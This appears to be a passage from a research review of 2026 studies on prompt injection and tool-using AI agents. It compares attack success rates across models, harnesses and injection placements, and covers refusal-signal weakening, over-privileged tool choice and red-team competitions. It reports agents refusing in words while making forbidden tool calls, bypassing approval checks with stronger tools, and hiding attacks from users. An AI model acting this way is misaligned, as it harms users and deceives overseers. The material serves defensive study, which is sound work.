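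The inert group may still affect an agent's behavior. *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026) tested harmless "skills", which are written instructions for doing a type of task. With the same requests, tools and environments, agents that had the skills carried out more unsafe actions than agents without them. One put a phone in a microwave and turned it on, even though it recognized the danger. The harmful requests came from the user, so the finding may not apply to prompt injection, but it shows that useful and harmless additions can change what an agent will do.

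Each group of tools is present in half of the eight main versions, so every run contributes to every comparison. About 800 independent runs, or 100 per version, would usually be enough to detect a 10-point change in the attack success rate from any one group. Testing whether two groups reinforce each other would take about four times as many. The runs should cover many different tasks, because repeating a few would reveal little about the rest. The cost would be low with small models. Rashidi ran 460 trials for less than 36 cents.

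## Do tools change how the model itself behaves?

A new tool might also make the model itself more willing to obey hostile text, which would raise the middle term in the formula for the chance of harm. Researchers have mostly studied this with harmful requests from users rather than injections. They give a model similar requests with and without tools and count how often it refuses.

### Refusals with and without tools

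Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, tested eight open-weight models on AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful tasks for agents. They kept the requests the same and changed the rest of the prompt in steps. In the third step, the model could see tools that would carry out the request, but the prompt told it to answer in ordinary prose. These are the refusal rates for five of the models:

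| Model | No tools | Prompt encourages tool use, but no tools | Tools visible, model told to answer in prose | Model told to call the tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.1% | 96.3% | 39.5% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 96.8% | 96.9% | 73.0% | 29.5% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 89.2% | 97.4% | 64.2% | 60.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.8% | 98.1% | 82.6% | 79.4% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 93.5% | 94.0% | 85.0% | 78.0% |

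Encouraging tool use made little difference by itself. Refusals fell in all eight models once the tools were visible, and this step accounted for 35–88% of the total fall. The prompt in this step still contained a general instruction to make tool calls, which contradicted the request for prose. Without that instruction, the step accounted for 23–62% of the total fall.

However, the scoring method also changed when tools were added. A language model judged the answers in the tests without tools, while a program checked for calls to the relevant tools in the other tests. Rodríguez and colleagues acknowledge that such differences may explain part of the gap.

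Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, wrote 384 harmful requests in matching chat and tool versions. They scored the tool calls by fixed criteria, such as whether the agent asked for protected patient data or skipped a required approval. Qwen3-14B refused 75% of the requests in chat, but with tools it made an unsafe call for 52% of those same requests. For the other four models, this figure ranged from 10% to 29%. Command R 7B had the lowest figure, but it made a tool call for only 11% of the harmful requests, and all of those calls were unsafe.

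Only the tool versions named particular tools, so these gaps reflect the wording of the requests as well as the presence of tools. Replacing a neutral system prompt with one that included safety reminders lowered Gemma 3 27B's figure from 25% to 3%, but Qwen3-14B's only from 63% to 39%.

A model can even refuse a request in words while using its tools to carry it out. Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, found this in all six models they tested. When the system prompt encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 refused in its final answer 266 times, and in 211 of those cases it had also attempted a forbidden tool call. Every run included tools, so the study can't show what adding them changed, but it does show that a written refusal is poor evidence of safe behaviour.

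Cartagena and Teixeira also found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 avoided forbidden calls in 80% of runs with a neutral prompt, compared with 21–33% for the other models. Most of this advantage came from Claude making no tool calls at all, which happened in 74% of runs. Among runs with at least one call, all six models avoided forbidden calls only 11–24% of the time. These rates are low partly because, in most of its domains, the test counted any call to a tool that returned data as forbidden.

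The effect also appears when the tools can't do the harm themselves. In *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically*, Takehi, Hachiuma and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models images with harmful questions, such as how to pickpocket the person shown. The tools could only zoom in, label objects, read text or run code on the image. With these tools, the average rate of failing to refuse rose from about 32% to 38%. The increase was 2.3 percentage points for GPT-5.4, 4.7 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 12.6 for GLM-5V-Turbo.

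Takehi and colleagues ruled out some simple explanations. A fake zoom tool that returned the original image produced almost the same failure rate as a real one (34.2% and 34.0%), so the new visual detail wasn't responsible. Shorter prompts gave a similar increase in failures. The problem also appeared outside their own harness. Gemini 3 Flash failed to refuse 33% of the time in its ordinary mode and 48% in Google's built-in mode for examining images with tools.

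Among requests that a model had refused without tools, failures were close to zero when it made no tool call and became more common with each call. The researchers suggest that tool output buries the original request, and repeating the request and image just before the final answer did reduce failures. But a model already inclined to help may also call more tools, so the calls may not be the cause.

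### A weaker or rotated refusal signal

Several of these studies looked for an explanation in the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it reads. Researchers feed the model many harmful and harmless requests, average the activations for each group, and subtract one average from the other. This gives a direction, and they score a new request by its position along it. Adding tools could weaken this signal, so that harmful requests score lower, or rotate it, so that a different direction separates harmful from harmless requests.

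Gupta and colleagues found a weaker signal in four of their five models. In the fifth, Llama-3.1-70B, the score hardly changed but the direction rotated. The similarity between its chat and tool directions was only 0.21, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. Rodríguez and colleagues measured 0.26 for the same model using different requests. Command R 7B's signal was both weaker and rotated.

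A low score predicted unsafe calls fairly well in all five models, but this doesn't show that it causes them. When Gupta and colleagues reset the score to its value in chat, only 13–34% of unsafe calls disappeared in four of the models. In Gemma 3 27B, 90% disappeared, but almost always because the model stopped calling tools. Removing the measured direction from Qwen3-14B made it refuse more often in chat (94% instead of 78%), so this direction may not be what produces refusals in that model.

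Rodríguez and colleagues found that models could still tell harmful requests from harmless ones when they had tools. However, a request had to register as more harmful before the model refused it. Those refusals were also easier to break. An automated attack that adds optimized text to the request overcame all of Llama-3.1-70B's refusals with tools within 40 steps, but none of its refusals in chat. (The comparison covered only requests that the model had refused both ways.)

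Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Specifications Matter*, investigated which part of an agent's prompt weakens the signal. Llama-3.1-8B refused 58% of their harmful requests in chat and 3% as an agent. They added the parts of the agent's prompt one at a time and measured how well the refusal score from chat still separated harmful requests from harmless ones. In this measure, 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect:

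| What the model read besides the request | Separation |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat prompt | 0.927 |
| Chat prompt padded to the length of the agent's prompt | 0.916 |
| Chat prompt and a description of the agent's role | 0.933 |
| The same, with instructions for using tools | 0.891 |
| The same, with tool definitions in the usual structured format | 0.740 |
| Tool definitions rewritten as plain text | 0.885 |
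| Tool definitions in the usual format, but with nonsense words | 0.776 |

The format of the definitions mattered more than their meaning, and Qwen3-8B and Mistral-7B showed the same pattern. Pan and colleagues suggest that training on tool use teaches models to treat this format as a cue to act. If nonsense tools weaken the signal almost as much as real ones, they might also affect a model's refusals, but the researchers measured only the internal score for these tools.

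They also tested whether the format affects behaviour. When they subtracted the format's average effect from Llama-3.1-8B's activations, refusals rose from 5% to 47.5% and harmful tool calls fell from 95% to 45%. Subtracting twice as much made 77.5% of the outputs unusable. The format therefore contributes to the unsafe calls, but subtracting its effect is not yet a practical defence.

### Choosing a stronger tool than the task needs

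An agent's tools can also lead it to take unnecessary risks even when the request is harmless. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) built 544 scenarios with six tools each. Any of the six could complete the task, but three had more power than the task needed. The weaker tools returned temporary errors, such as a lost connection. In one scenario, the user asks the agent to record an employee's new manager. The agent can use the normal personnel system or bypass the usual checks by overwriting the database directly.

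The researchers counted how often an agent used a stronger tool before it had tried all the weaker ones. The rate was below 10% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5, but 64.9% for Qwen3-8B. Errors made the problem worse. GPT-5.2 chose a stronger tool immediately in 5 scenarios, after trying one weaker tool in 13, and after trying two in 35.

Training a model to refuse harmful requests did not reliably stop it from choosing overly powerful tools. This training raised Qwen2.5-7B's refusal rate on AgentHarm from 22% to 86%, but the rate at which the model chose such tools also rose, from 50% to 61%. Training aimed directly at this problem lowered Qwen3-8B's rate from 64.9% to 27.0%.

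Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, tried a cheaper remedy on the same scenarios. They added a label to each tool's description, such as "administer, cost 8/10". They compared this with an instruction to use the least powerful tool that would work and, as a control, with irrelevant labels showing response times. These are the results for Qwen3.5-397B:

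| Information added | Used a stronger tool before trying all the weaker ones | Used a stronger tool at any point | Completed the task without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.4% | 77.2% | 18.8% |
| Response times | 42.5% | 78.7% | 19.5% |
| Privilege labels | 19.1% | 73.0% | 21.5% |
| Instruction | 9.9% | 53.5% | 39.5% |
| Privilege labels and instruction | 2.9% | 39.3% | 51.1% |

The privilege labels halved the rate in the first column, but mostly by delaying when the agent used stronger tools. The agent often tried each weaker tool once and then used a stronger one, even though a second attempt with any weaker tool would have worked. The instruction probably did better partly because it explicitly told the agent to retry.

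Labels lowered the early use of stronger tools in seven of the eight models. The exception was Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose rate was already only 1.5%. It often stopped after three errors and reported the failure, so it completed only 20% of the tasks. Irrelevant labels raised DeepSeek-v3.2's rate from 18.6% to 30.7%, mainly because the model used tools more often. Changing the tools' descriptions therefore altered the model's behaviour, even though the tools could still do the same things.

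### Which results apply to prompt injection?

A model can refuse a harmful request because of its content, but an injected request may have harmless content. "Send this file to Anna" is a normal request if it comes from the user, but an attack if a stranger planted it in a web page. To resist the attack, the model has to recognise where the instruction came from.

In *Readable Before Actionable*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) studied this signal separately from harmfulness. They gave models the same command in two roles, for example as a calculation to carry out and as part of a note to summarize. A simple classifier could use the models' activations to tell the two roles apart, scoring about 0.92 on the same 0.5-to-1 scale. Adjusting Qwen-2.5-7B's activations along the direction that separates the roles reduced the attack success rate from 46% to 26% in a controlled test, with no loss of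 accuracy on ordinary tasks. This fits the finding by Ye and colleagues that injections work when a model mistakes tool text for the user's. But Yu and colleagues didn't compare models with and without tools, so their results don't show whether tools weaken this signal as they weaken refusals.

Weaker refusals could still matter when an injection asks for something plainly harmful, because the harm would otherwise give the model a second reason to decline. Among the refusal studies, only Pan and colleagues tested injection directly. Their defence, SafeKeep, has the model read the tool definitions as plain text and judge whether a request is safe before the agent can act. On InjecAgent, SafeKeep lowered the average attack success rate across four models from 25.6% to 2.5%. With the definitions in their usual format, the same kind of check lowered it only to about 21%, so the format also seems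 to affect how well models detect injections.

The test has important limits. GPT-5.4-mini already had a rate of 0% without SafeKeep, so all the improvement came from the other three models. Many of InjecAgent's attacks are plainly harmful, and a safety check may not catch subtler ones, such as AutoDojo's ordinary-looking invoice. The researchers also didn't measure whether the agent finished the user's task after an injection, so SafeKeep's effect on utility is unknown.

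The other refusal results have not been tested for injection, and Gupta and colleagues note that their setup can't produce an indirect attack. The effect of repeated tool calls may not carry over to injection. Takehi and colleagues saw refusals fail more often as calls accumulated, but injections in Rashidi's small experiment succeeded less often when they came later in a task.

The studies of overly powerful tools had no attacker either. A malicious server can write its own error messages, so it might be able to push an agent towards a more powerful tool without giving an instruction that the agent could refuse. It could also label a dangerous tool as harmless. Parkinson and colleagues found that privilege labels still helped when 30% of them were random, but an attacker would choose the false labels deliberately.

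## Does the safest model stay the safest in another setup?

If one model resists prompt injection better than another in every product, a customer can choose it without knowing its exact attack success rate, which varies by product. Several research teams have tested whether model rankings stay the same across setups by running the same models in more than one.

### The same hostile text in two places

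Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, ran 13 models in AgentDojo's four simulated workplaces. They gave each agent a tool under the attacker's control and put hostile text either in that tool's output or in its description. The text was identical down to the last byte, and the user's task, the attacker's goal, the harness and the scoring also stayed the same. These are the attack success rates for two of the models:

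| Suite | GPT-5.4, output | GPT-5.4, description | GPT-4.1, output | GPT-4.1, description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 0% | 18.1% | 57.8% | 8.9% |
| Slack | 0% | 28.6% | 96.0% | 4.0% |
| Travel | 0% | 40.5% | 48.6% | 14.3% |
| Workspace | 0% | 30.4% | 17.1% | 0% |
| Average | 0% | 29.4% | 54.9% | 6.8% |

GPT-5.4 looks much safer than GPT-4.1 if you test only tool outputs, but less safe if you test only descriptions. This change of order is called a ranking inversion. It occurs when the difference between two models' rates has opposite signs in the two setups. GPT-5.4's rate minus GPT-4.1's is 0 − 54.9 = −54.9 points on outputs and 29.4 − 6.8 = +22.6 points on descriptions.

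Of the 78 possible pairs of the thirteen models, 35 (44.9%) changed order between the ranking on outputs and the ranking on descriptions. About half would change order if the two rankings were unrelated, so a model's rank on outputs barely predicted its rank on descriptions. The share of pairs that changed order ranged from 38.5% in Travel to 57.7% in Workspace.

GPT-5.4 was the safest model on outputs but sixth on descriptions, where Llama-3.3-70B was safest with an average rate of 4.8%. Gemini-3-Flash ranked second on outputs (8.8%) but last on descriptions (74.6%).

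*GitInject* (2026) reports an even sharper contrast for a single model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, in an automated software-development workflow. The researchers reworded each of two attacks ten times. All 20 versions succeeded when placed in a project configuration file, and all 20 failed when placed in the text of a pull request. Each version ran only once in each location, but the location clearly mattered much more here than the wording.

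### How large are the reversals?

Some of the 35 inversions are close to ties. Mistral-Small and Llama-3.3-70B, for example, differed by only 0.2 points on outputs. The large inversions mostly involve a few models. The averages differ by at least 10 points in both places for 18 of the 35 pairs, and 10 of those pairs include Gemini-3-Flash. Without Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-5.4, 19 of the remaining 55 pairs are still inverted, but only 5 by at least 10 points in both places.

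Eight of the models ran 175 cases in each place, and the other five ran 403. This difference doesn't explain the inversions, because 16 of the 38 pairs of models with equal numbers of cases (42%) were inverted too.

Sakib and colleagues also calculated how much a test of outputs alone would underestimate each model's risk, compared with the worse of the two places in each suite. The mean underestimate was 9.1 points, but the median was only 1.4. Gemini-3-Flash (65.8 points) and GPT-5.4 (29.4 points) account for most of the mean, which falls to 2.1 without them. For most models, then, testing outputs alone gives a result close to the worst case. But these two were the only models that averaged below 10% on outputs, so a customer relying on that test would have picked one of them.

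A model's weaker place in three suites predicted its weaker place in the fourth in 40 of 52 cases (77%), while always guessing "output" would have been right in 34. Both counts treat the three ties as cases where the output was the weaker place. The whole advantage comes from GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3-Flash, which were more vulnerable to injections in descriptions in every suite. For the other eleven models, the prediction was right in 32 of 44 cases, and always guessing "output" would have been right in 34.

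The study covers only two places for hostile text, a tool's description and its output, and one main family of such text. The same text may not test both places equally, since wording that seems natural in a description may look odd in an output. A description is also in the prompt from the start, whereas an output reaches the model only if it calls the tool. Part of the gap could therefore come from how often a model reads the text rather than how readily it follows it.

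Sakib and colleagues also repeated the comparison outside AgentDojo, running four models through four simple scenarios, five times each with the injection in the tool descriptions and five times with it in the tool outputs. Gemini-3-Flash was again much more vulnerable through descriptions (100% against 0%), and GPT-4.1 through outputs (100% against 50%). But Llama-3.3-70B, which had been more vulnerable through outputs in every AgentDojo suite, was now more vulnerable through descriptions (75% against 25%). These rates are rough because there were only four scenarios, but they suggest that where a model is more vulnerable may depend on the setup.

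The importance of the description scores depends on who can attack. To plant text in a description, an attacker has to write or change a tool that the agent uses, which a stranger who can only send an email can't do. A company that writes all its own tools therefore has good reason to care mainly about outputs, where GPT-5.4 resisted this particular text every time. A company whose staff install MCP servers from the internet needs both scores.

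### Defences that protect only one place

The setup also matters when researchers compare defences. Sakib and colleagues tested three of AgentDojo's defences on three models in the Banking suite. The first repeats the user's request to the model, and the second, spotlighting, puts markers around tool outputs to show that they are data. The third, the tool filter, selects the tools for a task before the agent starts work.

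| Defence | Attack success rate, output | Attack success rate, description | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.1% | 51.1% | 64.6% |
| Repeating the request | 10.4% | 54.6% | 72.9% |
| Spotlighting | 17.4% | 53.9% | 68.8% |
| Tool filter | 0.0% | 0.0% | 27.1% |

Repeating the request cut the success rate on outputs by almost half but gave no protection against hostile descriptions. Spotlighting hardly helped in either place. Both defences deal with text that arrives while the agent is working, and a description is in the prompt before that. (The increases of about three points on descriptions may be chance.)

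The tool filter stopped every attack in both places because it withheld tools from the model. It also made the agent less useful, cutting completed tasks from 64.6% to 27.1%. In Shavit's analysis of GPT-4o across AgentDojo's suites, the same defence caused no measurable loss of usefulness. A defence's effect on usefulness can evidently depend on the model and the tasks, just as an attack success rate does.

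Nor does the zero show that the filter is secure, since Sakib and colleagues did not design the hostile text to get past it.

### Changing only the harness

The software around the model can change the result even when the hostile text stays where it is. Bagmar and Saraf (2026), in *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised*, studied coding agents that set up a software project by following its documentation. An attacker had altered the project's files so that the agent would install something unsafe. The researchers counted an attack as caught only if the agent avoided or flagged it before the installation. They ran two of Anthropic's models both in Claude Code, the company's own coding agent, and in GitHub's Copilot CLI:

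| Model | Attack | Caught in Claude Code | Caught in Copilot CLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Untrusted package source on the same computer | 10 of 10 | 9 of 30 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Untrusted package source on the internet | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Altered configuration | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Untrusted package source on the same computer | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
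| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Untrusted package source on the internet | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Altered configuration | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

For Sonnet, the better harness depends on the attack. Claude Code did better against the altered configuration, while Copilot CLI did better against the untrusted internet source and misleading package names. Copilot CLI caught 55 of the 60 attacks that used misleading package names, and Claude Code caught 37.

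Bagmar and Saraf attribute this to two safeguards. Claude Code pauses before it runs a command, which gives the model a chance to act on anything it has identified as suspicious. Copilot CLI's prompt contains security instructions, which seem to make the model more likely to treat unfamiliar internet addresses as suspicious. Their explanation is plausible, but the experiment changed the whole harness at once, so it can't show which feature was responsible.

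The ranking of the two models did not change, however. Opus did at least as well as Sonnet on all 13 of the study's attacks in both harnesses. Most of the attacks were tested with one example repeated ten times, so the results are reliable for those examples but might not hold for similar ones. These attacks are also harder to recognise than an email that tells an assistant to do something unrelated, because the user had asked the agent to follow the project's documentation.

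In a larger comparison, the ranking did change. Bai, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *HarnessRisk*, put four models in three harnesses and ran 128 cases three times in each combination. Every case paired an ordinary task with an attacker's instruction in something the agent had to process, such as a web page, a configuration guide or a stored memory. These are the attack success rates:

| Model | OpenClaw | Nanobot | Hermes |
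|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M3 | 31.2% | 26.8% | 14.8% |
| GLM-5.2 | 54.7% | 12.6% | 23.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54.0% | 37.3% | 65.4% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 80.9% | 55.2% | 65.6% |

MiniMax M3 was the safest model in OpenClaw and Hermes, but GLM-5.2 was the safest in Nanobot. Attacks on GLM-5.2 succeeded more than four times as often in OpenClaw as in Nanobot. GLM-5.2 completed 93% to 97% of the ordinary tasks in all three harnesses, so it was not safer in Nanobot simply because it did less work. Kimi K2.6 had the highest attack success rate in every harness, though only by 0.2 points in Hermes. A customer could have ruled out Kimi K2.6 by testing in any of the three harnesses, but the safer choice between GLM-5.2 and MiniMax M3 depended on the harness.

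Bai and colleagues suggest that the harnesses differ in how they present the source of a text and what the user has authorised. In one case, GLM-5.2 released credentials in OpenClaw but refused the corresponding request in Nanobot. The researchers acknowledge that individual runs like these don't establish the cause.

*MMSKILLRISK* (2026) tested skills (packages of instructions for an agent) whose images an attacker had tampered with. It ran three models in both Codex and Claude Code on the same 108 cases. Attacks on Kimi-K3 succeeded 38.0% of the time in Codex and 17.6% in Claude Code, while the model completed 97.6% of its ordinary tasks in both. The attack success rates in Codex and Claude Code were 65.7% and 50.9% for Kimi-K2.6, and 32.4% and 27.8% for Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next was therefore the safest of the three in Codex, but Kimi-K3 was the safest in Claude Code.

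Qwen3.8-Flash-Next was safer than Kimi-K3 in Codex but less safe in Claude Code. With 108 cases for each model in each setup, 35 attacks succeeded against Qwen and 41 against Kimi-K3 in Codex, compared with 30 and 19 in Claude Code. Either gap between the models could be due to chance. The drop in successful attacks on Kimi-K3, from 41 in Codex to 19 in Claude Code, is much stronger evidence that the setup affects vulnerability.

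The evidence doesn't support a general ranking of Claude Code and Codex by safety. When the researchers put the same malicious content in the skills' text instead of the images, Kimi-K2.6 and Qwen3.8-Flash-Next both did slightly better in Codex. *HarnessSafe* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also found an advantage for Codex, in a study of attacks that stay in an agent's memory, skills or tools and take effect in a later task. GPT-5.6-Sol scored 62.3 in Codex and 39.4 in Claude Code, on a scale where 100 means that the agent never came into contact with the hostile material and 0 means that the attack ran to completion. The two studies used different models and attacks, so their results don't contradict each other.

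A larger study found the same instability in web agents. *Harness Matters* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combined seven models with six harnesses and tested them against attacks that included hostile web pages, deceptive page designs and harmful requests from users. Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest average resistance across the harnesses, at 77.1% of attacks, and ranked first in four of the six. But it ranked last in a harness called Agent-E, where it resisted 75.2% of attacks and GPT-4o resisted 83.8%. GPT-4o resisted only 42.9% in another harness, Skyvern 2.0.

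These figures leave out attacks that failed when the agent also couldn't do a harmless version of the same task. This keeps an incompetent agent from looking secure, but it means the combinations are not all scored on the same cases. Wu and colleagues therefore repeated their analysis under extreme assumptions about the missing cases, and the effects of model and harness remained significant.

Which model was safest also depended on the type of attack. Qwen3-VL-30B was the worst model when users made harmful requests, complying 57.9% of the time, compared with 3.3% for Claude Opus 4.5. In the prompt injection cases it was the best, with an attack success rate of 27.8%, compared with 36.0% for Opus. For injection in this experiment, the choice of harness made more difference than the choice of model. Attack success rates ranged from 28% to 38% across the seven models and from 8% to 49% across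 the harnesses. However, the prompt injection category included some pages with no injected text, where an agent could still do something unsafe, such as entering a card number nobody had asked for.

### Why the effects do not simply add up

In statistics, two factors interact when the effect of one depends on the other. In the experiment by Sakib and colleagues, moving hostile text from tool outputs to tool descriptions raised GPT-5.4's attack success rate by 29.4 points and lowered GPT-4.1's by 48.1. The interaction is the difference between those changes, or 77.5 points. If the move had changed every model's rate by the same amount, the ranking of the models would have stayed the same.

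Where the injection is placed has large effects on individual models, but the effects run in opposite directions and partly cancel out in the average. Across all 13 models, the average rate was 37.5% on outputs and 31.5% on descriptions.

Sakib and colleagues tested whether the effect of place differed between language models by comparing two statistical models of their 6,830 attack attempts. One assumed the same effect for every language model, and the other allowed a separate effect for each. The second had 12 extra terms, which by chance alone would improve the fit by about 12 on the scale they used, but the fit improved by 1,036. Their appendix gives a different figure for a similar comparison, also far too large to be chance. The differences between language models varied even more with the attacker's goal than with the place, so changing the goal can probably reorder the models too.

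Changing the harness can affect models by very different amounts without changing their ranking. When Bagmar and Saraf moved the attack whose untrusted source was on the same computer from Claude Code to Copilot CLI, Opus's detection rate fell from 100% to 30% and Sonnet's from 30% to 0%, so Opus stayed ahead. Wu and colleagues found a highly significant interaction between model and harness, but that test alone would not have shown that any models changed places. The individual rates, such as those for Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-4o in Agent-E, show that some did.

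The same reasoning applies to claims that one type of setup is safer. *Bridging AI and Software Security* (Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues, 2025) made an early comparison between agents that used MCP and agents that called their tools directly through the model provider's own interface, known as function calling. The comparison covered 3,250 attack scenarios and seven models, and a language model judged whether each attack succeeded.

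| Target of the attack | Function calling | MCP |
|---|---|---|
| The language model | 59% | 68% |
| The surrounding software | 88% | 57% |
| Overall | 73.5% | 62.6% |

MCP looks safer overall only because attacks on the surrounding software, such as tampering with the data passed to a tool, succeeded less often with it. Attacks on the language model, which include prompt injection, succeeded more often with MCP. The overall rates are close to a simple average of the two rows above them, as if attackers chose each target equally often. If more than about 77% of the attacks were aimed at the language model, function calling would have the lower overall rate. Gasmi and colleagues used default settings on two cloud providers in 2025, so the exact percentages may no longer hold. But based on their results, a company worried mainly about prompt injection would choose function calling, and one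 worried mainly about attacks on the software would choose MCP.

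## How much of the resistance belongs to the model?

Model rankings can change with the setup, but some models resist injection so much better than others that the choice of model can outweigh the choice of software around it. The clearest evidence comes from Shaikh and Montaruli (2026), in *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*. They tested 18 models in 12 agent frameworks, which are ready-made harnesses that developers use to build their own agents. (One of the twelve was OpenAI's plain programming interface, which served as a baseline.)

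### Eighteen models in twelve frameworks

Each agent had access to a trusted MCP server, with tools for handling files and contacting web addresses, and to a malicious one. The user made a harmless request. The researchers tried 45 attacks, most of which put hostile text in a tool's description. In most cases, an attack counted as successful if the agent read a bait file or made a tool call containing the attacker's address or a planted secret. Overall, 22.9% of attacks succeeded, but the rate varied enormously by model:

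| Model | Successful attacks | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 2 of 465 | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8 of 530 | 1.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 19 of 534 | 3.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 44 of 354 | 12.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77 of 530 | 14.5% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 233 of 533 | 43.7% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 245 of 493 | 49.7% |

The frameworks differed much less. Averaged over all the models, nine of the twelve had rates between 23.4% and 26.1%. Switching between those nine would gain a company little on average, while replacing Nova Pro with Opus 4.8 would prevent about 97% of the successful attacks in this test.

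The other three frameworks stood out for reasons unrelated to deliberate protection. The rate was 34.4% in smolagents, which presents tools to the model as Python code, and 16.6% in Pydantic AI, which rejects duplicate tool names. That rule stopped 14 of the attacks before the model read anything, and the researchers counted the 250 affected runs as resisted. Without those runs, Pydantic AI's rate is 123 of 492, or 25%, similar to the others.

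In AG2, the rate was only 4.6%, because its software rarely completed the outgoing call that the attacker needed. This was true for all 18 models, so a framework can protect a weak model. But Shaikh and Montaruli didn't measure whether the agents could still do their users' work, and software that fails to complete an attacker's calls may also fail to complete the user's. They advise against choosing AG2 because of this result.

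The averages also obscure differences between models. Across the nine similar frameworks, Llama 4 Maverick's rate varied by 36.5 percentage points, while DeepSeek-R1's did not vary. The median spread was 10.2 points.

The researchers also read the frameworks' code and found that none checks tool descriptions for hostile text. The first factor in the formula for the chance of harm was therefore high almost everywhere. The last factor was too, because every agent had tools for reading files and sending data. The model was the only part of the agent designed to resist, so the study measured how much models differ when nothing else protects the user. It didn't test a protective configuration. Alhindi's experiment did, and permissions alone cut the attack success rate against GPT-4o-mini from 48% to 7%.

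Shaikh and Montaruli tested a simple scanner that checks tool descriptions for instructions, encoded text and unusual length. It flagged 20 of the 45 attacks and 9 of 125 harmless descriptions. They also reported the lack of checks to four organisations responsible for this software, and all four rejected the reports. LangChain's developers, for example, replied that their library was not the right place for validation.

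A low rate doesn't always mean that a model is resistant. DeepSeek-R1 had a rate of 3.6% here, but most attacks on it succeeded in the tests by Zhao and colleagues. Its rate may be low here because it made few tool calls in these frameworks. The evidence of resistance is better for Opus 4.8, which explicitly refused 223 times and cited the poisoned description. In 4 of its 10 failures, however, Claude Sonnet 5 identified the text as a prompt injection and still made the attacker's call.

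### A competition with 464 attackers

The 45 attacks were based on published techniques, so some models may have seen similar ones in training. Human attackers can invent new ones. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made 271,588 attempts against 13 models.

In each scenario, an agent was partway through a task, and the participant wrote part of an email, file or web page that the agent was about to read. Participants could see the conversation so far and knew which harmful action they had to make the agent take. In most scenarios, they also had to make the agent hide the attack from the user in its final answer. For instance, one attack had to make an email assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave the message out of its summary.

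Participants succeeded in 8,648 attempts, or 3.2% of the total. The rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates are conservative because an attempt could count as a success only if the participant submitted it for judging, and only about a quarter were submitted. Despite Opus 4.5's low rate, at least one attack on it worked in 13 of the 37 main scenarios, compared with all 37 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. For every model, successes kept accumulating at a roughly steady rate as participants made more attempts.

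The overall rate also depended on the type of agent:

| Type of agent | Scenarios | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Tool use, such as a shopping or healthcare assistant | 18 | 4.82% |
| Computer use, with a mouse and keyboard | 8 | 3.13% |
| Coding | 15 | 2.51% |

Dziemian and colleagues suggest that the coding scenarios were harder to attack because they were based on real transcripts, which may resemble the models' safety training. The weakest setting varied by model. Attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded more often in computer use (1.1%) than in tool use (0.6%), as did attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro (16.2% against 8.9%). Gemini 2.5 Pro would still have ranked last, with the highest overall attack success rate, without the computer-use scenarios.

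After the competition, the researchers reran 2,679 successful attacks on all 13 models and two others. Opus 4.5 was again the most resistant, with an attack success rate of 2.5%. But Gemini 2.5 Pro (45%) was no longer the most vulnerable, because Qwen3 VL 235B (53%) and Nova 1 Premier (51%) did worse.

The reruns also showed that attacks transferred much more easily in one direction than the other. The 44 attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models. The attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL 235B never worked on Opus 4.5 and worked 1% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5, although they worked 25% to 64% of the time on more vulnerable models. This suggests that the models differ in a general ability to resist, since attacks should transfer about equally well in both directions if resistance depended only on how a model fit a particular setup. It also suggests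 that an attack that beats the most resistant model will usually work on the others.

Other factors may explain some of the asymmetry. The attacks on Opus 4.5 came from a minority of the scenarios, which may have been easy to attack whatever the model. Participants could also adapt an attack that worked on one model for use on another, which would make attacks look more transferable.

Every agent in a scenario had the same tools, and the organisers asked companies to switch off the filters they normally use alongside their models. The competition therefore compared models with little other protection, as the framework study did.

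### Testing one decision at a time

Bazinska, Mathys and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Agent Backbones*, isolated the model further by testing it without running the agent. Since the prompt contains all the information the model has about a task, researchers can save it when hostile text arrives, send it to any model and score the reply. In one example, a coding assistant's prompt includes a file of project rules to which an attacker has added an instruction to use a malicious package. The score depends on whether the reply includes the package or a plan to add it.

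Their benchmark, b3, has ten such situations, each in three versions. The first has a basic system prompt. The second has a stronger prompt, in some cases with more harmless text around the attack, and the third adds a check by the same model acting as a judge. The researchers collected attacks through an online game, in which players submitted 194,331 different attacks on seven models. About 11,000 succeeded, and the researchers kept 210 that worked best on average across the seven models.

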